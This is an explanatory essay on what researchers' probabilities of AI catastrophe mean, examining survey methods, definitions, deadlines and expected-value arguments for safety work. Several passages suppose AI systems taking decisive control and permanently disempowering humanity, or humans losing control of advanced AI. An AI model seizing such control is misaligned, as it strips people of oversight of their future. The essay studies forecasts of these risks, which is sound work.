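# How likely AI researchers think catastrophe is within a decade, and whether the case for safety work depends on it

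## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some who study it from outside, believe it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI safety work is the research and policy effort to prevent this. Many people in the field give their estimate of the likelihood of such a catastrophe as a percentage, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The practice drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted on X that AI could kill all humans. Harford's column *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes his next sentence, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Advocates of safety work rely on numbers like this one and critics attack them,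 often without agreeing on what they measure.

### Credence and frequency

Most percentages in daily life come from counting past events. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the example of an airline passenger's odds of dying in a crash, which are based on more than a hundred years of aviation data. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, similarly counted four natural pandemics in the past hundred years that killed on the order of a million people or more, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. The forecasters' own estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, with a combined figure of 22%, so they used judgment even though they had past pandemics to count.

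A percentage for AI catastrophe has to be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It can't be a measured frequency, because AI catastrophe has never happened, and nobody can run the arrival of advanced AI a thousand times and count the disasters. Shendruk remarks that if it had happened, we would all be gone. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates credence with a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against a wrist. The coin has already landed, so the 50% that the person gives to heads describes only their ignorance of which side is up.

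Philosophers can define credence precisely in terms of betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic version, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It uses a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A person's credence in the event is the price at which they would as readily buy the ticket as sell it, so someone with a credence of 10% would trade at ten cents. Someone who would buy at five cents but sell only at twenty has no single price, and their credence is better described as a range. The definition is also harder to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. One solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

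The betting account does require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance but gives existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, only 5%. A trader could sell this person a ticket that pays $1 in the event of extinction for ten cents, and buy from them a $1 catastrophe ticket for five. The catastrophe ticket pays out whenever the extinction ticket does, so the trader keeps at least five cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. A person can avoid Dutch books and still have credences that are wildly wrong about the world.

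A harder test is calibration, which requires that events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters face that test every day. Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, asks forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of everyone. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters can be tested this way, and we may learn something from them about the larger ones, but the link between the two is a matter of judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are offering "their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". Defenders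 of credences can accept both descriptions, since a hunch is a degree of belief, but they dispute how much weight an informed hunch deserves.

### From dozens of deaths to extinction

In this debate, "catastrophe" covers outcomes whose death tolls differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. The lowest threshold in common use is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. It appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for an accurate record on short-term forecasting questions). The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050.

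Higher thresholds vary between studies. An expert study announced by the University of Queensland (2026) defined a "catastrophic" outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The Forecasting Research Institute set its upper threshold at the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period, or over 800 million at today's population. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The same experts thus gave figures of 62% and of 5% or less for the same deadline, and a headline writer could describe either as the probability of "catastrophe".

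The two most severe outcomes on the scale are existential. In permanent disempowerment, humanity survives, but AI systems hold decisive control and people cannot regain it. In extinction, everyone dies. Extinction includes every smaller death toll, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Disempowerment fits the scale less neatly because it could happen with few or no deaths. Someone could therefore consistently think it far more likely than a mass-casualty disaster.

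Most of the confusion over p(doom) starts with what counts as doom. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a title that quotes Samuel Marks, asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. Disempowerment is the usual candidate, but people disagree about whether a comfortable life without control is comparable to death. A reader's comment under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, gives an example in which Alice puts p(doom) at 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob puts it at 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is especially worried about mass killing. They agree about what will happen and differ over what to call it, and perhaps over how much it matters, but anyone comparing the two numbers would think they expected different outcomes.

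### Deadlines and conditions

Even for the same outcome, probabilities can cover very different periods. King lists some of the meanings people use, such as AI killing us within 5 to 10 years, AI killing us within 80 to 200 years, or our dying shortly after someone builds AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, though each survey defines it differently. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us.

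If the question assumes that AGI is built, the answer is a conditional probability, which can differ a good deal from the overall probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years and a 20% chance that, if it comes, extinction follows within the same ten years. If AI short of AGI poses no threat of extinction, the overall ten-year figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. That person can honestly answer "20%" or "10%", depending on how they interpret the question. A listener may object to the 20% because they doubt that AGI is near, or to the 10% because they doubt that AGI is dangerous.

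The meaning of a probability also depends on any assumptions about what people will do. The experts in the University of Queensland study thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. Hubinger also said "more than 10%", but he was talking about the death of every human within ten years and stated no assumption of inaction.

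### From a century to a decade

Many forecasts cover a century or the years to 2100, while the most discussed recent ones cover a decade. Converting between the two takes an assumption about how the danger falls over time. The simplest is that every decade carries the same risk. Surviving the century then means surviving ten such decades in a row. If P is the probability for the century and d the probability for each decade,

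(1 − d)¹⁰ = 1 − P, and so d = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10).

If the risk over the century is 5%, the risk per decade, d, is 0.51%, or about 1 in 200. For small risks, dividing the century figure by ten gives nearly the same answer. By the same formula, a 10% risk per decade becomes 65% over a century.

Constant risk is a reasonable first guess for pandemics but a poor one for AI if most of the danger comes with AGI. A forecaster might be sure that AGI will arrive this century, give it a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and expect a 5% chance of catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is. Their estimate of the risk would be 5% for the century and about 2.5% for the next decade, which is five times what the constant-risk formula gives. If they were certain that AGI would arrive early in the decade, they would put nearly the whole 5% there. A century figure of 5% is therefore compatible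 with anything from almost zero to 5% for the coming decade, but no more, because the risk over the century includes the risk over its first decade.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures also show that the risk is uneven over time. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of over a tenth of humanity dying at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Subtracting these medians gives a rough estimate of about 2 percentage points per decade between 2030 and 2050, and about 1 point per decade afterwards.

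Deadlines also change when people repeat forecasts. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to just over four. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years implies a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the probability for that period.

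### Expected value and the difference that work makes

Most writers on the subject use expected value to make decisions from probabilities. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, if a cyclist has a 10% chance of losing a $600 bicycle to a thief this year, the expected loss is 0.10 × $600, or $60. A better lock would cut the chance to 4% and the expected loss to $24, so the lock is worth $36 a year to the cyclist. By this measure, the cyclist should pay $20 for it but not $50.

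A neighbor with an identical bicycle lives on a rougher street, where the chance of theft is 30%. The thieves there carry bolt cutters, so the better lock would only lower the chance to 29%. The lock is worth $6 to the neighbor, a sixth of its value on the safer street, even though the neighbor's risk of theft is three times as high.

Three quantities are in play here, and arguments about AI often run them together. Baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if a given person or project does nothing (10% for the cyclist, 30% for the neighbor). The difference made is the amount by which the person, project or sum of money changes that probability (six percentage points against one). The value at stake is what the catastrophe would destroy. The worth of the work depends directly on the last two:

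value of work = difference made × value at stake.

Baseline risk limits how much risk a project can remove, even though it does not appear in the formula. It also matters when people describe a project's effect as a share of the risk. Removing 1% of the risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is 10%, but by only 0.01 percentage points if the baseline is 1%.

The mathematician Gowers (2026) applies the formula to AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is 0.001 times a world population of just over eight billion, which treats the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point. If the 0.1% were instead a relative reduction from a 10% baseline, the expected number would be about 800,000.

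Forecasters also need to state whose inaction defines the baseline. For a single researcher choosing a career, the baseline includes everything that everyone else will do about the problem. For the field as a whole, it is the risk in a world with no safety work at all, which may be much higher. The University of Queensland study gives some idea of the gap: experts put 18 kinds of risk above 10% without action, but only 5 on the assumption of "pragmatic mitigations". People who give a p(doom) rarely say which baseline they mean. Even a precise p(doom) doesn't show how much any particular project would lower the risk.

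### Two arguments for safety work

The high-probability argument starts from the claim that catastrophe is fairly likely, and soon enough to kill people who are alive now. At a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the expected toll is about 800 million deaths among people alive today. Work that removed even a thousandth of that risk would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. People can find that worth paying for without holding an unusual view about future generations. The argument depends on the probability estimate being roughly right and on the work actually lowering the risk.

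The low-probability argument belongs to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern in choosing what to do now. If humanity survives, the people yet to live could vastly outnumber those alive today, and an existential catastrophe would prevent those people from living or take away their freedom to shape their lives. If, for illustration, a hundred trillion lives lie ahead, a project that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save. Proponents intend the argument to hold even for someone who thinks AI catastrophe very improbable, which is also why critics compare it to Pascal's mugging, in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige one to act absurdly.

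## What have large surveys of AI researchers found?

The high-probability argument depends on an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, and the best-known estimate from AI researchers as a group is 5%. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research organization AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, half of the people who answered its most widely assigned extinction question gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question did not specify a time frame.

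AI Impacts has yet to publish the 2024 results. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, that they were "coming soon". In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the outcome, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed its deadline to wait for them. The 2023 answers, now three years old, are therefore the latest available. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 forecast for human-level AI.

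*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of researchers from 2012 and 2013, before Grace's surveys began, about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and what risks it would bring. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A decade later, Grace's respondents gave a similar date for a 50% chance, 2047.

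### Invitations and random assignment

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people (92%), and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. In 2022 the team had surveyed only a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 (17%) replied. The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate.

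In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

No respondent saw the whole survey, because the team sent most questions to random subsets of 5% to 50% of respondents. This let them ask more questions while keeping the median time to about 16 minutes. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the small numbers for individual questions don't show that people were skipping them, as some critics have assumed. Random assignment also lets the team test the effect of different wordings. The groups differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause.

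### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, which went to the full sample, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

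Later, respondents directly estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of them answered a question about future AI advances causing this, with no deadline. A quarter answered one about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing it, and another quarter answered the first question with "within the next 100 years" added. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the numbers of respondents and the shares come from Grace and colleagues.

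| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

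Some of these answers seem inconsistent. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks, because the share answering 10% or more was 47% for the broader question and 51% for loss of control. That difference was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, both popular round numbers. Even if the wording made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

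Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Respondents may think nearly all of the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The 9% mean for an "extremely bad" impact is harder to explain, since the same people's answers averaged 14% to 19% when the question was about extinction or disempowerment alone. One would expect the 9% figure to be the higher one, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and that question is conditional on very powerful AI arriving. Respondents probably gave lower numbers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of them milder.

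### The spread of opinion

For the no-deadline question, the mean (16.2%) is more than three times the median (5%) because some of the 1,321 respondents gave very high probabilities. At least half answered 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. Since 47% answered 10% or more, hardly anyone chose a number between 5% and 10%, which suggests that people were picking round numbers.

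A writer who wants a single figure can therefore choose between quite different ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". This mean is nearly three times the median for the same question, and the statement omits that the question also covered disempowerment. Newspapers used the median but made the same omission. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the results that January, the headlines were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It may be a small part, as some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments.

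Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. But 55% of those who answered a question about other people's fears attributed those fears largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

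The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates did not rise even though researchers as a group came to expect powerful AI much sooner. The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT.

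### Who did not answer

About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. If the others were less worried than those who responded, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues reply that this response rate is normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which predicted a rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

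A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if people's opinions affect whether they reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how different a self-selected group can be. People who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the no-deadline question, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Self-selection is one likely reason for the gap, but the wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

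AI Impacts tried to prevent this self-selection. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could still recognize the organizers' names or follow links to earlier surveys. In 2022, however, Grace had sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Response rates differed little between the versions.

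The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The low share of industry researchers hardly affects the result, because researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely than average to reply and gave a higher median, 10%, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall figures.

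Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suggested to Scientific American that more junior people were more likely to answer because they get less email. Authors with over 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But the opinions of those who did respond were much like everyone else's, with 59% giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of the whole sample.

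Mitchell also objected that the team left out conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT and AIES. Grace and colleagues can show that adding four venues in 2023 made little difference to the answers, but none of the four specializes in ethics. Researchers in that field might well answer differently, because many think talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

In its most persuasive check, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry about AI, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

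### A worst case for dropouts

In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page of the survey, so few researchers could have given up partway through because they found the extinction questions silly, as some critics suspect. AI Impacts nevertheless worked out the worst case, in which the people who didn't answer were the least worried about extinction. Of every 100 people who started the survey, the 5 least worried would leave before the end and the next 5 would skip the extinction question, leaving 90 answers. The median of the original 100 would then be at about the 40th lowest of those 90 answers, or roughly the 45th percentile. In the actual data, the answer at that percentile is still 5%.

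Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

A similar calculation can't account for the researchers who never opened the survey, because there are too many of them. The respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more make up only about 9% of everyone the team contacted. If all the non-respondents would have answered 1%, the median for the whole group would be 1%. The other checks make that very unlikely, but they are indirect.

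### Leading questions and quick answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the organizers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

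Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question on long-run impact, but not to the three direct questions about extinction, which do not include the assumption and produced higher numbers. Van Erven's complaint is stronger. Respondents who had to spell out each step leading to extinction might find the sequence less likely, or might think of a danger they had overlooked. The survey did not test either possibility.

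Changes of wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but those asked about the automation of all occupations, which should happen at about the same time, gave 2116. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates put the even-chance point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave dates for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues treat these differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

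In one experiment, members of the public, all college graduates, estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than the others did. AI researchers might also write 5% when they mean a tiny probability, but AI Impacts doubts it. It argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and that a misunderstanding about tiny numbers can't explain why so many respondents gave 10% or more. These are reasonable replies, but AI Impacts could settle the matter by giving the same examples to a random half of the respondents in its next survey.

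Dietterich also doubted that many respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey results support him. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said so about when such machines will arrive. AI Impacts cites the same percentages to show that people strongly concerned about AI did not dominate the sample. But that argument also implies that most of the answers came from people with no special knowledge of the question.

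Respondents who had thought about the issue a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. How the groups differed on long-run impact is unclear because two tables in the published paper conflict. One shows that 71% of the people who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, but the other shows a median of 5% for people who had thought more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that the participants least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn about them.

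Grace thinks the numbers are worth collecting, though she does not present them as reliable forecasts, because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey shows that this is false, even if the answers are hasty guesses.

### Ties to effective altruism

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources where they do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its influence on the field's agenda.

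Grace answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She adds that she has written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Funders are more likely to influence which questions an organization asks than how thousands of strangers answer them. The decision to ask about extinction does reflect the interests of AI Impacts, and Grace defends it by saying that the subject deserves at least one survey.

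Outsiders can also check the work, because the team registered its analysis plan before the 2023 survey and published the questions and anonymized answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the data, with code that anyone can run.

### Results from other surveys

A University College London team polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and its conclusion seems to contradict Grace's. Karanam, a member of the team, added "Our survey suggests not" to the title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of those researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and only 9% saw more risks. But most of Grace's respondents were also optimists, and nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad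 outcome. A researcher can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of disaster. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, so the non-response objection applies more strongly to it than to Grace's.

Two older surveys suggest somewhat less concern. In 2019, a group led by Baobao Zhang asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML a similar question about long-run impact, and 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That question was about plausibility, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could reasonably have agreed.

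*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two questions differ too much to establish a trend.

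### No question about the next ten years

The only deadline in any of the four questions in Grace's survey is 100 years, so none of them is about the next ten years. A probability for 100 years gives only an upper limit on the probability for the first ten.

In 2023, 59% of respondents asked about the next 100 years gave extinction or severe disempowerment less than a 10% chance. Most of them therefore could not consistently have accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years at the time, though some may have changed their minds in the three years since.

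## How likely do researchers think catastrophe is within ten years?

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts about much nearer dates than the hundred years in Grace's survey. Members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have answered forecasting questions in regular waves since June 2025. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked them about catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The panel's estimate for the coming decade should fall between its answers for 2030 and 2050. Later in 2026, individual researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, gave estimates for periods of three to ten years, and most of these were far higher than the panel's.

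### The panel's forecasts

When the institute introduced the panel in November 2025, it listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Fewer than half of these experts come from computer science or the AI industry, whereas everyone in Grace's sample had published AI research. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The four groups of experts gave similar answers to questions about AI progress, but answers varied widely within the groups. In the early waves, the institute asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard mathematics problems, by 2040. The top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the bottom quarter at 30% or less.

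The main question in the ninth wave was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans on cognitive and physical tasks. The institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

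Ten years from now is the end of 2036. If the risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, the medians imply about 0.4% by then with slow progress and about 2% with rapid progress. An expert who expects the worst danger soon after 2030 would give a higher figure for 2036, but no higher than their own figure for 2050. The probability of extinction can't be higher than these figures, and an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

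These forecasts take into account what people are expected to do about the danger. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

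In the tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the benefits of AI, not about catastrophe. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel as a whole expects rapid progress both to lengthen lives and to increase the risk of mass death.

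### A smaller disaster by 2035

The panel gave far higher probabilities for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Asked when the event would happen if it happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

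Multiplying the two answers gives a rough probability for 2035:

0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31, or 31%.

The same calculation gives 35% for superforecasters. For 2031, it gives about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

These products are approximate because they combine medians, and the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%, and the chance of an early date if the event happens at 20%, 50% and 80%, though not necessarily in that order. The product of the medians, 62% and 50%, is 31%. But if the expert who said 30% also said 20%, the one who said 62% said 80%, and the one who said 90% said 50%, their own probabilities for the early date are about 6%, 50% and 45%, and the median is 45%. With a different pairing, the median could be as low as 15%.

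Multiplying each expert's own two answers before taking the median avoids this problem. The institute did something similar to estimate how much of this century's total catastrophic risk the panel attributes to AI. It divided each respondent's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median share is 67%.

Another set of short-term figures comes from a University of Queensland study, which covered 272 experts, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. For each kind of risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, and MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows the averages. In a chart from the study, Axios gives a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons. The study counted $100 billion in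 financial losses as catastrophic even if nobody died, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. They also assume no new precautions, and because they are means, they may be well above the typical answer.

### How likely is rapid progress?

The panel's figures for a global catastrophe are conditional on slow or rapid progress. Combining them into an overall probability requires a probability for each scenario:

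P(catastrophe) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe if that scenario happens).

In the panel's first wave, in 2025, experts forecast that, on average, 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The institute originally reported this figure as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which makes it the obvious candidate for the rapid scenario's probability. However, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress.

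A share of votes and a probability can be very different. Suppose Ann is sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. She answers 23%. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise expects that nobody will. He also answers 23%, because that is the average share he expects. Ann thinks a majority for rapid progress is impossible, while Ben gives it a 23% chance. A vote for "rapid" also doesn't mean that the whole scenario has come true, since a panelist could choose it as the closest of the three descriptions even if robots were still clumsy. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report.

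A question from the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, is a better guide to the panel's view of timing. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That is a true probability, although it still depends on panelists' opinions. The definition required a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

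In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The institute's headline for this result has AGI arriving by 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date for an even chance to the late 2050s. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

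If the panel gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, it should give the rapid scenario a much lower one, because that scenario has to arrive by 2030 and includes physical work. Suppose the chance is 10%, and treat all other futures as equivalent to slow progress. The overall probability that an AI-related catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036 is then

0.10 × 2.2% + 0.90 × 0.36% ≈ 0.5%.

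Using 23% instead of 10% raises the estimate to 0.8%. Both estimates are probably a little low, because moderate progress should be more dangerous than slow progress. Still, the panel's overall ten-year figure seems to be around 1% or less.

The panel may be expecting AI to progress too slowly. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organization METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3.1 hours. AI had already made most of the progress the panel expected for the year, with more than seven months left.

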